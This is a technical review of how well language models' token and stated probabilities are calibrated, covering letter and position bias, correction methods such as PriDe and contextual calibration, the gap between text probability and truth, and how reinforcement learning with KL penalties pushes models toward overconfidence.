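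A related quantity, P(IK), is the probability that the model knows the answer, estimated before it proposes one. Kadavath and colleagues trained an extra output to predict it from the question. After training on trivia, P(IK) had a discrimination score (AUROC) of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.61 on passages with a missing word. Training on several kinds of task, including such passages, raised the score on the passages to 0.85. P(IK) was often poorly calibrated on unfamiliar tasks.

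P(True) is still a common baseline. For example, *Truth in Contrast* (2026) includes it among nine baselines for scoring true and false statements in eight languages. Recent results are mixed. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested it on questions about tables and found an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.61 (0.5 is chance) in three models. For a Gemini model, P(True) scored 0.51, while the confidence the model stated in words scored 0.81.

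*Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) gives more support for judging answers one at a time. It tested models including Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS-120B on general, academic and medical questions. When a model chose the best of several candidate answers, the confidence score from that choice was usually the worst at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Replacing it with a separate judgement of the chosen answer improved the ranking in all five comparisons where the original score had come last. Evaluators can't assume that P(True) will work on a new task, but they can test it on questions with known answers.

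### Preferences for letters and positions

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested 20 models for a preference for particular letters. In one test, they put every right answer under the same letter. Llama-30B, an open model, normally got 53 per cent of MMLU questions right, but it got 68 per cent when every right answer was A and 41 per cent when every right answer was D. GPT-3.5 ranged from 61 per cent with D to 74 per cent with C.

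Their summary measure is the standard deviation of the model's recall across the answer letters. The recall for a letter is the share of questions the model gets right among those where that letter is the right answer. The standard deviation is zero for a model with no preference. Counting how often a model picks each letter would be misleading if some letters were the right answer more often than others. This imbalance is a risk in tests that models write. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that the models it tested favoured certain positions for the right answer when they wrote questions, and that some larger models did so more strongly.

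A preference for A could be a preference for the letter or for whatever comes first. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be B and the second D. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, the standard deviation barely changed, from 5.5 to 5.1 points. When they instead removed the letters and had the model write out its choice, the standard deviation fell to 1.0. Most of the bias in GPT-3.5 therefore came from the letters. In some other models, including Llama-30B, a clear preference for certain positions remained. Removing the letters usually lowers accuracy, so it is rarely a good solution.

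Newer models still show position bias to varying degrees. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models were much less biased, and that adding "Let's think step by step" reduced the bias in almost all models. Zheng and colleagues had found that step-by-step reasoning made little difference for GPT-3.5. In the 2026 paper, adding five examples without reasoning to the prompt increased the bias in two Qwen3 models and in DeepSeek-V3.2, even though it improved most models overall. The examples that improved calibration for Kadavath and colleagues may therefore also introduce a bias, and an evaluator who uses them should test for it.

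### Averaging over orders

Suppose a model has to choose between Canberra and Sydney as the capital of Australia. It gives Canberra a probability of 0.8 when Canberra is listed first, as option A, and 0.6 when it is listed second, as option B. The average is 0.7. A preference for A raises Canberra's probability in the first order and lowers it in the second, so averaging cancels most of its effect.

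Zheng and colleagues propose a way to estimate the preference itself, which they call PriDe. It assumes that

P(letter) ∝ preference for the letter × probability of the option beside it

In the example, the odds of A against B are 0.8/0.2 = 4 in the first order and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 in the second. Let b be the odds the model would give A if the options had no content, and c the odds it would give Canberra if it had no letter preference. Then b × c = 4 and b / c = 0.67, so b = 1.63 and c = 2.45. Converted to probabilities, these odds give a preference of 0.62 for A and a corrected probability of 0.71 for Canberra. The corrected probability differs slightly from 0.70 because this method averages log-odds instead of probabilities.

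Averaging over every order of four options takes 24 runs per question. Rotating the options takes only four runs and puts each option beside each letter once, but it keeps most neighbouring options together. PriDe reorders the options on only a small share of the questions, such as 5 per cent, to estimate the model's preference for certain letters. It then divides that preference out of the answer probabilities for the remaining questions, which need one run each. This works if the preference is similar across questions, and Zheng and colleagues found that it roughly was.

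Averaging over answer orders does not remove bias that is independent of order. If the model gives extra probability to "Sydney" because the word is common, it will do so in both positions. Overconfidence can also remain, but Zheng and colleagues found that averaging flattens the distribution, so it could make a calibrated model underconfident.

The average also doesn't show how much the order mattered. Probabilities of 1.0 and 0.4 have the same average as 0.8 and 0.6. A model that always picks A, whatever the cities are, averages 0.5, and so does a model that gives each city 0.5 in both orders. An evaluator should report the separate values, or at least their range, along with the average.

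### Preferences for labels

Words such as "Positive" and "Yes" can have the same problem as letters. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) tested GPT-3 with prompts that gave a few labelled examples and then a new case. On film reviews, reordering the same four examples could change the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54 to 93 per cent. The model favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt or came near its end. After three positive examples followed by one negative, it labelled nearly 90 per cent of reviews negative. It also favoured common words, predicting "book" 11 times as often as "artist" in a test where the topics were equally common.

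Zhao and colleagues measured the preference by replacing the new case with a content-free input such as "N/A". With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 0.618 and "Negative" 0.382 for this input. Their correction, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its content-free probability. If a real review gets 0.70 for "Positive", the corrected scores are 0.70/0.618 = 1.13 and 0.30/0.382 = 0.79, which become 0.59 and 0.41 when rescaled to sum to 1. The correction raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy at classifying news by topic from 44 to 74 per cent when the prompt contained no examples.

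The method makes all labels equally likely for a content-free input, so, like the PMI score, it ignores how common each label really is. Zhao and colleagues point out that, despite its name, it does not aim at calibration in the statistical sense. The content-free input may also not be neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) gives the example of asking whether a sentence answers a question when both are "N/A". The match between them biases the model towards answering yes. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three inputs, "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string, but all three could cause the same bias.

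### The first token and the written answer

The probability of a letter as the first token may not match what a post-trained model goes on to write. The model might start with "Sure", or refuse to answer.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable letter with the written answer in six chat models from 2023. They asked each question with its options in ten different orders and used a trained classifier to identify the choice in the written text. On MMLU, with an instruction to give only a letter, the two disagreed in these shares of cases:

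| Model | Disagreement | Accuracy of written answer | Accuracy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

Two methods can have similar accuracy and still disagree on many questions. Llama 2 70B's accuracy fell by less than 2 points from one method to the other, although the two gave different answers to more than one question in eight.

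On survey questions about public issues, the disagreement between the most probable first token and the written answer reached 66 per cent for the smallest Llama 2 model, partly because the model often refused to answer. Stricter instructions generally reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it. Including an example of the answer format in the prompt could increase it. When the example ended in "Answer: C", the most probable first token for Llama 2 70B was "C" about 85 per cent of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

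In five of the six models, written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the options changed order. Refusals may explain part of this, since a model that always refuses gives the same answer whatever the order. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), also found written answers more robust to changes in the prompt, except in a Mistral model whose first tokens already matched its written answers.

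These results concern small or old models, and the disagreement fell with size in the Llama 2 family. With a newer model, an evaluator can add up the probabilities of the answer letters and compare a sample of first-token choices with the model's written answers. Starting the answer with "The answer is (" would push the model towards a letter, but the result would then describe how the model completes an answer that someone else began, and it might have declined to give that answer on its own.

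### When the prompt fixes the odds

In all these tests, the evaluator can only judge the probabilities over many questions. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2025) uses prompts that determine the right probability for each case. If a bag holds 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, and someone draws one without looking, "red" should have a probability of about 0.50. GPT-4o gave it 0.997.

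The researchers tested twelve models from 2023 and 2024, eight of them in both base and instruction-tuned versions. They used about 165,000 problems on colours, 34,000 on other pairs such as spruce and cedar, and 4,500 that asked for a random whole number from an interval. They instructed the tuned models to give probabilities that matched the numbers. For each option, they added up the probabilities of common spellings, with and without a capital letter or a leading space.

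Their main measure is the distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. With two options it works out as

√((π₁ − p₁)² + (π₂ − p₂)²)

where π is the model's probability and p the correct one. On the colour problems, a rule that gave probability 1 to the more numerous colour had an average distance of 0.47. Six of the twelve tuned models did better than this, with GPT-3.5 best at 0.30. A rule that always gave 0.7 to the more numerous colour scored 0.15, better than every model. On the spruce-and-cedar kind of problem, no model beat even the first rule. The OpenAI models put much of their probability on other words there, which adds to the distance.

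The tuned models usually concentrated too much probability on one option. When picking a number from an interval, the open tuned models gave their most probable number an average probability of 0.66, compared with 0.28 for their base versions, when the correct value was 0.23. The base models are hard to assess on colours because they put only 30 to 54 per cent of their probability on the two colours.

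Changing the colour words could reverse the answer. With 51 purple marbles and 98 white ones, purple should get 0.34, but Llama-3.1-8B gave it 0.69. With the colours swapped, white should also get 0.34, but the model gave it 0.03. The two answers average 0.36, which happens to be almost right. For GPT-4o-mini, the order of the colour words also mattered. When purple came first, the model put most of its probability on purple in all 100 combinations of numbers. When white came first, it tended to favour the more numerous colour.

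Lovering and colleagues also estimated how common each number is in a large collection of web text. On the colour problems, the base models did worse when one number was much more common than the other, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.71. The OpenAI models did better in such cases, with correlations of −0.40 to −0.61. Frequency may not be the cause, because small numbers are more common than large ones, so numbers that differ greatly in frequency often differ greatly in size. A model that always gives the colours similar probabilities will be least accurate when the numbers are very unequal, which is also when a model that puts all the probability on the larger group will be most accurate.

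GPT-4o's 0.997 probably reflects mostly which word the model would write, and red is the best single guess by a small margin. As an estimate of the chance of drawing red, 0.997 would be a large error on a simple problem. Newer models can calculate harder odds than these. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, gave models starting probabilities and experimental results, and compared their updated probabilities with those from Bayes' rule. Without reasoning, the models' answers generally didn't match the rule. When a formula existed, modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities, and when none did, they came close by using code. A model that can work out the odds this way might still put nearly all its probability on "red" when it has to name a colour immediately.

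## The probability of a text and the probability that it is true

"Red" was a sensible word for GPT-4o to write, but the 0.997 it gave the word was a poor estimate of the odds. A base model's probability for a text can also differ from the probability that the text is true, because the cross-entropy loss compares the model's forecasts with what people wrote, whether or not it was true. If a perfect text predictor gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3 after "The capital of Australia is", then 30 per cent of such texts continue with "Sydney". An evaluator needs a reason to treat that 0.3 as the probability that Sydney is the capital.

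### When the text is an answer key

The numbers agree when correct answers reliably follow questions, as in the answer key of a quiz book. Let W be the answer that someone wrote after a question, and T the true answer. Take all the cases in which the model gives a candidate answer a the probability v. Calibration about text means that P(W = a) = v among these cases, and calibration about truth means that P(T = a) = v. "W = a" and "T = a" can come apart only where the written answer is wrong, so

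|P(W = a) − P(T = a)| ≤ P(W ≠ T)

If the key contains no mistakes, the right-hand side is zero, and a model that is calibrated about text is also calibrated about truth. If the key is wrong in 2 per cent of the cases where v = 0.7, between 68 and 72 per cent of those candidates are true.

The answer key's error rate has to be low within each group of cases that have the same forecast, not just on average over the whole key. A key with 2 per cent errors might have nearly all of them in questions about popular misconceptions, and a model that had learned those errors would give high probabilities to false answers.

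The person who wrote an answer key knew that the capital of Australia is Canberra, so if a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 rather than 1 there, the gap reflects only what the model has failed to learn. In other kinds of text, the probability also reflects the ignorance, habits and disagreements of the people who wrote it.

### A mixture of writers

Suppose that 80 per cent of the people who write about some question are informed and give the right answer 95 per cent of the time, while the other 20 per cent give it 40 per cent of the time. The share of texts with the right answer is

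0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.84

and a perfect text predictor gives the right answer this probability. If each group's confidence matched its record, the informed writers would be 95 per cent sure of their answers and the others 40 per cent sure. Neither group believes anything to degree 0.84.

Someone who has read all the texts can also make a better estimate than 0.84. On a question with two possible answers, the majority among eleven randomly chosen writers would be right 99.6 per cent of the time. Wagner and Abend (2026) similarly argue in *Express Your Doubts*, an ICML position paper, that when human judges' mistakes behave like random noise, the share of judges who choose an answer understates the chance that it is correct.

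Many mistakes are shared, however. Suppose instead that only 30 per cent of the writers are informed, and that a popular misconception leaves the rest with a 10 per cent chance of being right. The right answer now has a probability of 0.355. If everyone who is wrong repeats the misconception, the misconception has a probability of 0.645, so the model's top answer is false even though the model is still perfectly calibrated about text.

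### How the prompt shifts the mixture

A model doesn't have to average over all writers, because the text before a question contains clues about who is writing. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) demonstrates this with an artificial encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. Some authors believe one set of statements, some believe another, and some believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. After a small network was trained on 10,000 short articles, its internal state encoded which kind of author had written the text so far. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposes that large models trained on real text similarly group writers who tend to be truthful into a common persona, and continue in that persona when the context suggests it.

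Bayes' rule gives the effect on an answer's probability. Suppose the writer in the 80/20 example has already answered a similar question wrongly in the same document. The probability that a writer is informed and answers wrongly is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and the probability that a writer is in the other group and answers wrongly is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The probability that this writer is informed therefore falls from 0.80 to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.12) = 0.25. The table gives the result for several contexts, assuming that a writer's answers are independent given the writer's group.

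| Earlier answers in the document | Chance that the writer is informed | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| One right | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| One wrong | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Five right | 0.997 | 0.95 |
| Five wrong | below 0.001 | 0.40 |

The probability ranges from 0.40 to 0.95 even though the model's knowledge about the question is the same in every row. An evaluator who puts five correctly answered questions before the test question therefore sets the format and also makes the document look like an answer key. This may be part of the reason such examples improved calibration for Kadavath and colleagues. A mistake in the examples would have the opposite effect, as could wording that suggests a careless or misinformed writer.

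### Three tasks with different ideal probabilities

Wagner and Abend distinguish completing a text, giving the best answer and estimating the probability of an event. Their main example is a biased coin. If it lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the ideal probabilities of "heads" are:

| Task | Ideal probability of "heads" |
|---|---|
| Completing a text about a toss | The share of such texts that say "heads", which may be more than 0.6 if writers favour the word |
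| Giving the best answer | 1 |
| Estimating the event | 0.6 |

If a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, the best strategy is to name heads with probability 1, which is right 60 per cent of the time. A model that matched the coin's odds, naming heads in 60 per cent of cases and tails in the rest, would be right only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 per cent of the time.

A small change of wording can turn one task into another. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should equal its share among continuations of that phrase. If the prompt instead quotes the phrase and asks which word is most likely to follow, and "are" is the most common continuation, its probability should be close to 1. Wagner and Abend argue that researchers who treated a gap between these two probabilities as a fault in the model were comparing different tasks. Similarly, if a model is asked for a birth date and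 one date is the best guess, it should give that date every time, whether it is confident or doubtful, so the date's probability need not reflect the model's confidence.

To relate text to events, they treat a text as the work of a writer who has beliefs and a rule f for turning those beliefs into words:

P(answer y | prompt) = Σ P(f | prompt) · P(f(beliefs) = y)

where the sum runs over possible rules. If the writer saw the outcome and always reports it, answers occur in texts as often as the outcomes occur in the world. The answer key is a case of this kind.

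If the writer did not see the outcome, two conditions must hold for the probability of writing "heads" to match the probability of heads. The writer's estimate must equal the event's true probability, and the writer must report faithfully, which here means writing each outcome as often as they think it is likely to occur. A writer who thinks heads has a probability of 0.6 must therefore write "heads" 60 per cent of the time. Anyone who wants to be right as often as possible would write it every time, so accuracy and faithful reporting conflict.

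The prompt affects the rule as well as the beliefs. By Bayes' rule, P(f | prompt) is proportional to P(f) · P(prompt | f), so example answers that each give a single best guess make rules that produce such answers more probable. For an uncertain event, examples can therefore make the imagined writer better informed while making the probability of "heads" a worse estimate of the odds.

The probability of a text can differ from the probability that it is true, even for facts that everyone has observed. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention a banana's colour when it is yellow. The writers have correct beliefs about bananas, but they report a biased sample of what they know.

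Wagner and Abend take figures from a 2022 survey of American adults on the shape of the Earth and imagine a model that answers "round" 80 per cent of the time, "flat" 10 per cent and "not sure" 10 per cent. Its answers would match the population's beliefs, but one conversation in ten would contain a confident falsehood, and no single conversation would show that people disagree. A model with access to the scientific evidence has no reason to give a flat Earth a 10 per cent chance. They want the model to describe both the disagreement and the evidence in every answer.

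### The case for stated probabilities

Their remedy is to ask the model for the probability itself, which they call second-order prediction. The accurate answer to a question about the coin's chance of landing heads is "60 per cent", so accuracy no longer requires the model to put all its probability on one side of the coin. The model's belief still has to be correct, but reporting it faithfully no longer conflicts with accuracy. The abstract on the conference's website, headed *Position*, calls this "the only theoretically sound method", but the paper makes an exception for a separate estimator trained to produce probabilities.

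Wagner and Abend add that developers can improve stated probabilities through ordinary post-training, whereas removing a preference for the word "heads" from token probabilities would require different data or a different loss. *ConfTuner* (2025) supports the claim about post-training. It trains models with a version of the Brier score that applies to the number a model states, and proves that the expected penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. A model with a 70% chance of being right should therefore give the token "70" a probability of 1, and the same holds for any other number. *AlphaBet* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to agents that forecast events, and tells them in the prompt that a proper scoring rule will penalise both overconfidence and reflexive hedging.

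The argument is about what models should be trained to do, and Wagner and Abend concede that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities. It also has a gap for base models, because a stated number is text too. When a base model writes "70%", it is predicting which number a writer would put there. People round to the nearest ten and are often overconfident. The less informed writers in the 80/20 example could be right 40 per cent of the time and still write "90% sure". Scoring the stated numbers against outcomes can correct this, but just asking for a number does not.

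### Where base models are calibrated anyway

Wagner and Abend argue that much of what the literature calls miscalibration is a category error, because the probability that a model gives an answer was never supposed to match the probability that the answer is correct. This plausibly explains overconfidence in post-trained models, because reward training favours the single best answer, but it doesn't fit the results for base models. Wagner and Abend list Kadavath and colleagues among the papers that generally find language models poorly calibrated, but Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Nakkiran and colleagues found the same for nearly all base models that answered trivia and mathematics questions immediately.

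More recent base models give similar results. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. They included the probabilities of all four options and found ECEs between 0.040 and 0.103.

The answer-key condition explains why this is possible. In text that looks like an exam question with lettered options, the right letter usually follows, written by someone who knew the answer. Wagner and Abend accept that text completion yields event probabilities when the data consist of complete and faithful reports, but they consider such data uncommon. The measured calibration on exam and trivia questions suggests that the training data for these questions are close enough to complete and faithful.

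Common misconceptions are a harder case, even though Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA. Their prompts listed the options and included examples from the test, which may have suggested that the text was by a writer who rejects popular errors. If the same question appeared alone in a casual conversation, the model could well repeat the misconception.

Contested claims have no answer key that all sides accept. The probability a base model gives to "yes" after "Does the death penalty deter murder?" depends on who usually answers that question in documents like the prompt. It could be high if the prompt starts with one newspaper's heading and low if it starts with another's. Both values might be perfectly calibrated as predictions of text without being estimates of the death penalty's effect.

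Future events have no answer key either. Texts from before an election contain forecasts, which authors often reduce to a single best guess. An evaluator could instead phrase the prompt as a later news report, so that the next words would state the result. An ideal text predictor's probabilities would then be its forecast. But a model is not trained on text from after its cutoff date, so low loss on the training text does not guarantee that it is calibrated on such reports.

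The available tests on future events provide little evidence about base models. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) used 1,613 pairs of questions and news items from the forecasting site Metaculus to compare models' stated and token confidence with the combined forecasts of the site's users. Both were poorly calibrated by that standard, and neither was clearly better. All the models were post-trained and had at most 8 billion parameters. Token confidence was measured as the average probability of the tokens in the model's answer, not the probability of "Yes".

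*Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Its method, which uses GPT-4o's log-probabilities, achieved a Brier score of 0.186 on forecasts checked about 240 days later. Answering 0.5 every time would score 0.25, and GPT-4o without the method scored about 0.23. Token probabilities can therefore carry information about the future, though this result came from a purpose-built estimator. Recent forecasting work such as *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) asks models to state a probability for each outcome.

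### Comparing stated and token probabilities

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) compared the two kinds of probability by fine-tuning GPT-3 to state its confidence in answers to arithmetic problems. The stated probabilities were better calibrated than a fine-tuned token probability on new problems with several correct answers, but less well calibrated on multiplication and division.

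The most often cited result is from Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), who asked models for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The stated probabilities were better calibrated than the models' own answer probabilities, and Wagner and Abend cite this to support their position. But the experiment used models tuned on human feedback, whose answer probabilities were already distorted, so it is not evidence against the answer probabilities of base models.

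Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared P(True) with stated percentages on base and post-trained versions of the same models. For each MMLU question, they proposed the four options one at a time and either read P(True) or asked the model for a percentage. P(True) had a lower ECE in all 18 combinations of model, training and prompt format. For the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, the ECE was 0.027 for P(True) and 0.173 for stated percentages.

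A low ECE can be misleading here, because one in four proposed options is right. Answering 0.25 every time would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. The base version of the smallest Gemma model had an ECE of 0.021 with P(True) but a Brier score of 0.188, so it did no better than always answering 0.25. Llama 3.1 70B had a Brier score of 0.099, which shows that its probabilities distinguished right options from wrong ones.

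Which method looks better can also depend on where the evaluator reads the token probability. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five open post-trained models four sets of questions, using the prompt from Tian and colleagues. They kept each answer and its stated probability fixed, then scored the answer's tokens in different contexts. Their token score is length-normalised. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and question set, the results were:

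| Score | Average value | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token score after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| Token score after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| Stated probability | the same in both cases | 0.702 |

Kim and Kang found that stated probabilities had a higher AUROC, the measure of discrimination, than the token score after the bare question, but a lower one after the original prompt. Most of this shift came from the instructions in the prompt, and moving the start of the answer made little difference. The better method by ECE differed from the better method by AUROC in 8 of the 20 combinations.

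Kim and Kang also found that, under a given prompt, the answer a model had generated from that prompt scored 0.187 higher on average than an answer the same model had generated from another prompt. A threshold that works for answers generated from the same prompt may therefore be too strict for answers that an evaluator supplies. Stated probabilities were not a good alternative. When the researchers supplied the answers, stated confidence was only 0.056 higher for right answers than for plausible wrong ones, and it was identical in 46 per cent of pairs.

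Such ties are common because models give only a few different numbers. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) found that the stated confidence of post-trained models was mostly high and did not correlate with accuracy on scientific questions. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), small base models gave mostly 8s and 10s. Larger base models gave more varied numbers, which agreed better with their token probabilities.

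*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) recovers some of the lost detail by combining the two methods. It prompts the model for a two-digit percentage, then computes the expected value from the probabilities of all the digits the model could have written. Suppose a model writes "95", with a probability of 0.6 that the tens digit is 9, 0.4 that it is 8, and 1 that the units digit is 5. The combined estimate is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 80 + 5 = 91 per cent.

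Neither measure has proved better overall. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) notes that the results of earlier comparisons vary by model and task, although token probabilities were consistently better calibrated in its own preliminary tests. These comparisons all concern correctness, so they don't show which measure better predicts a model's behaviour.

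### From phrases to states of the world

Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, treats the probability of a phrase as a measurement that needs calibrating against the world. The method first groups phrases by meaning and adds up their probabilities. A model might give "urgent review" 0.45 and "immediate escalation" 0.15 under one prompt, then 0.20 and 0.40 when the prompt is reworded, but the total for urgent language is 0.60 both times. A correction fitted on cases with known probabilities then converts these totals into probabilities of states. In Dixon's illustration, 0.60 for urgent language becomes a 0.51 probability that the case is urgent.

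Dixon had a model classify 200 pieces of market commentary into four states, such as "risk-on" (investors favour risky assets) and "unsure", and compared the probabilities of these phrases with percentages that the same model printed. Judged against manually checked labels, the phrase probabilities gave the right state 88.5 per cent of the time and the printed percentages 81.5 per cent. The phrase probabilities also had a Brier score 0.144 lower (95 per cent interval 0.078 to 0.214). This result counts against the view that stated probabilities are the only sound choice, at least for current models, though it comes from a single finance task.

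Another experiment used invented scenarios in which the probabilities of three states were known exactly. Dixon fitted the correction on 240 scenarios for each of two small OpenAI models and tested it on 100 others. The corrected probabilities were close to the true ones, and the 90 per cent uncertainty ranges contained the true values in 94 per cent of the new cases for one model and 90 per cent for the other.

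Without the correction, the phrase probabilities could be badly wrong. The correlation between their entropy and that of the true probabilities was about zero before the correction and 0.74 after it. In an example from a companion paper, *Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026), the raw probabilities were almost entirely on a falling market, while the reference probabilities favoured a rising one. The correction restored much of the missing probability.

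The presentation of the prompt also affected the result. Paraphrasing changed the result by less than a preset margin in 94 per cent of cases for one model and 100 per cent for the other. Putting the evidence before the definitions of the states reduced these figures to 71 and 81 per cent, although the information was the same. Dixon does not claim to measure a model's "true belief". The method produces a usable probability only for the states, prompts and model that the evaluator has tested, and only if the evaluator has cases with known answers to fit the correction.

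### A test against known facts and frequencies

A larger test from November 2026 also compares token probabilities with facts outside the model. Sengupta (2026), in *Depth or Description?*, ran 10,946 prompts on each of four models, from the Qwen, GLM, Nemotron and Gemma families. Some of the prompts asked whether named animals have certain attributes. The facts came from a standard table of 101 animals and 15 attributes. Sengupta pooled the four models' probabilities and measured log loss, which is the cross-entropy loss on the true answers:

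| Forecast | Log loss |
|---|---|
| Pooled token probabilities, no animal named | 0.760 |
| Overall frequency of each attribute | 0.573 |
| Pooled stated percentages | 0.51 |
| Pooled token probabilities | 0.299 |
| Frequency of each attribute in the animal's class | 0.251 |

Token probabilities were far better forecasts than the overall frequencies, and the improvement came from naming the animal. But they did not beat a forecast based only on the animal's class, such as mammal or bird, and how common each attribute is in that class. The difference between these two forecasts was within the range of chance. Sengupta concludes that the test gives no evidence that the models have information about a named animal beyond what its class implies. Good probabilities on known facts may therefore reflect base rates for a narrower group.

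The stated percentages were almost as accurate as the token probabilities (87.9 per cent against 88.7 per cent) and had a similar ECE. Their log loss was much higher because the models answered exactly 0 or 100 in 89 to 99 per cent of these requests. When the pooled stated percentage was close to 0, the animal had the attribute 7 per cent of the time. Such confident mistakes greatly increase log loss but have little effect on the ECE.

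Token probabilities can be just as extreme. Nearly 95 per cent of Gemma's were below 0.01 or above 0.99. Fitting a temperature of about 6.5, which turns 0.99 into 0.67, reduced its log loss from 0.693 to 0.261. The four models' pooled probabilities had a different error, as they were too low for "yes" at every level. Attributes with a pooled probability near 0.45 were present 78 per cent of the time, and those near 0.75 were present 98 per cent of the time. A temperature cannot correct this error, because it moves probabilities towards or away from 0.5 and cannot raise them all.

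Sengupta also asked models how common various features are in each class of animals, irises and breast tumours, and compared the answers with frequencies in real data. For animals, the pooled token probabilities were off by 0.105 on average, compared with 0.127 for frequencies counted from the training data. For tumours, they were off by 0.099, compared with 0.043 for counts from all the training data and 0.175 for counts from one case per class. The models may have seen all three data sets during their own training, so results on unfamiliar subjects could be worse. In a decision task on the same data, the token probabilities were about as useful as 2 to 10 labelled cases per class.

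## How instruction tuning and reinforcement learning change the probabilities

Most of the results showing good calibration so far come from base models, but most of the models people use have been post-trained. How post-training changes their probabilities depends mainly on the training objective. Supervised fine-tuning keeps the cross-entropy loss but changes the training text. Reinforcement learning replaces the loss with a reward, and the usual rewards are highest when the model puts all its probability on its best answer.

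### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it pushes the model towards calibration on its new examples. This helps an evaluator if the examples are correct answers to questions like those in the test, and less if they mostly teach tone and format. Fine-tuning sets are small, and developers often go through them several times, so the model can overfit them. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) followed seven confidence scores during fine-tuning and measured how well each ranked right answers above wrong ones, with zero meaning no better than chance. On a reading test, the result for average token probability rose from 0.064 to 0.364 after one pass, then fell to 0.345 by the end of training. The result for another score fell from 0.094 to −0.039 and then to −0.238.

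### Why reward favours certainty

Take a group of questions that look alike to the model, on which A is right 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so A earns 0.6 on average and B earns 0.4. If the model answers A with probability q, its expected reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

This is a straight line that rises with q, so it is highest at q = 1, just as always naming heads was the best strategy for the biased coin. The model then has a confidence of 1 and is right 60 per cent of the time.

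Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. They point out that it would happen even if the reward captured people's preferences perfectly and training explored every possible response. If several responses tie for the highest reward, the model can divide its probability among them in any way, but every other response gets zero probability.

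Many scoring schemes also give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes this about benchmarks. If a right answer scores 1, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, more than "I don't know" does.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

To prevent collapse, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(y) be the starting model's probability of response y, π(y) the new probability and r(y) the expected reward. Training then maximises

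Σ π(y)·r(y) − β·KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation of the optimum. The probabilities must add up to 1, so add a multiplier λ for that constraint and set the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

r(y) − β·(ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for ln π(y) gives ln π₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant that is the same for every response. Therefore

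new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the starting model in the example is calibrated, with probabilities of 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, and β is 0.1. A's weight is then 0.6 × e⁶ = 242 and B's is 0.4 × e⁴ = 21.8. Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.92 and 0.08. The top answer is still right only 60 per cent of the time, so the calibration error has risen from zero to 0.32.

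A stronger penalty (a larger β) distorts the probabilities less. With β = 1, A would have a probability of 0.65. With β = 0.01, B would have a probability of about 1 in 700 million.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and exp(reward/β) as the evidence. Under this interpretation, the example counts the same knowledge twice, because the starting probabilities already reflected how often A is right and the reward adds it again as new evidence.

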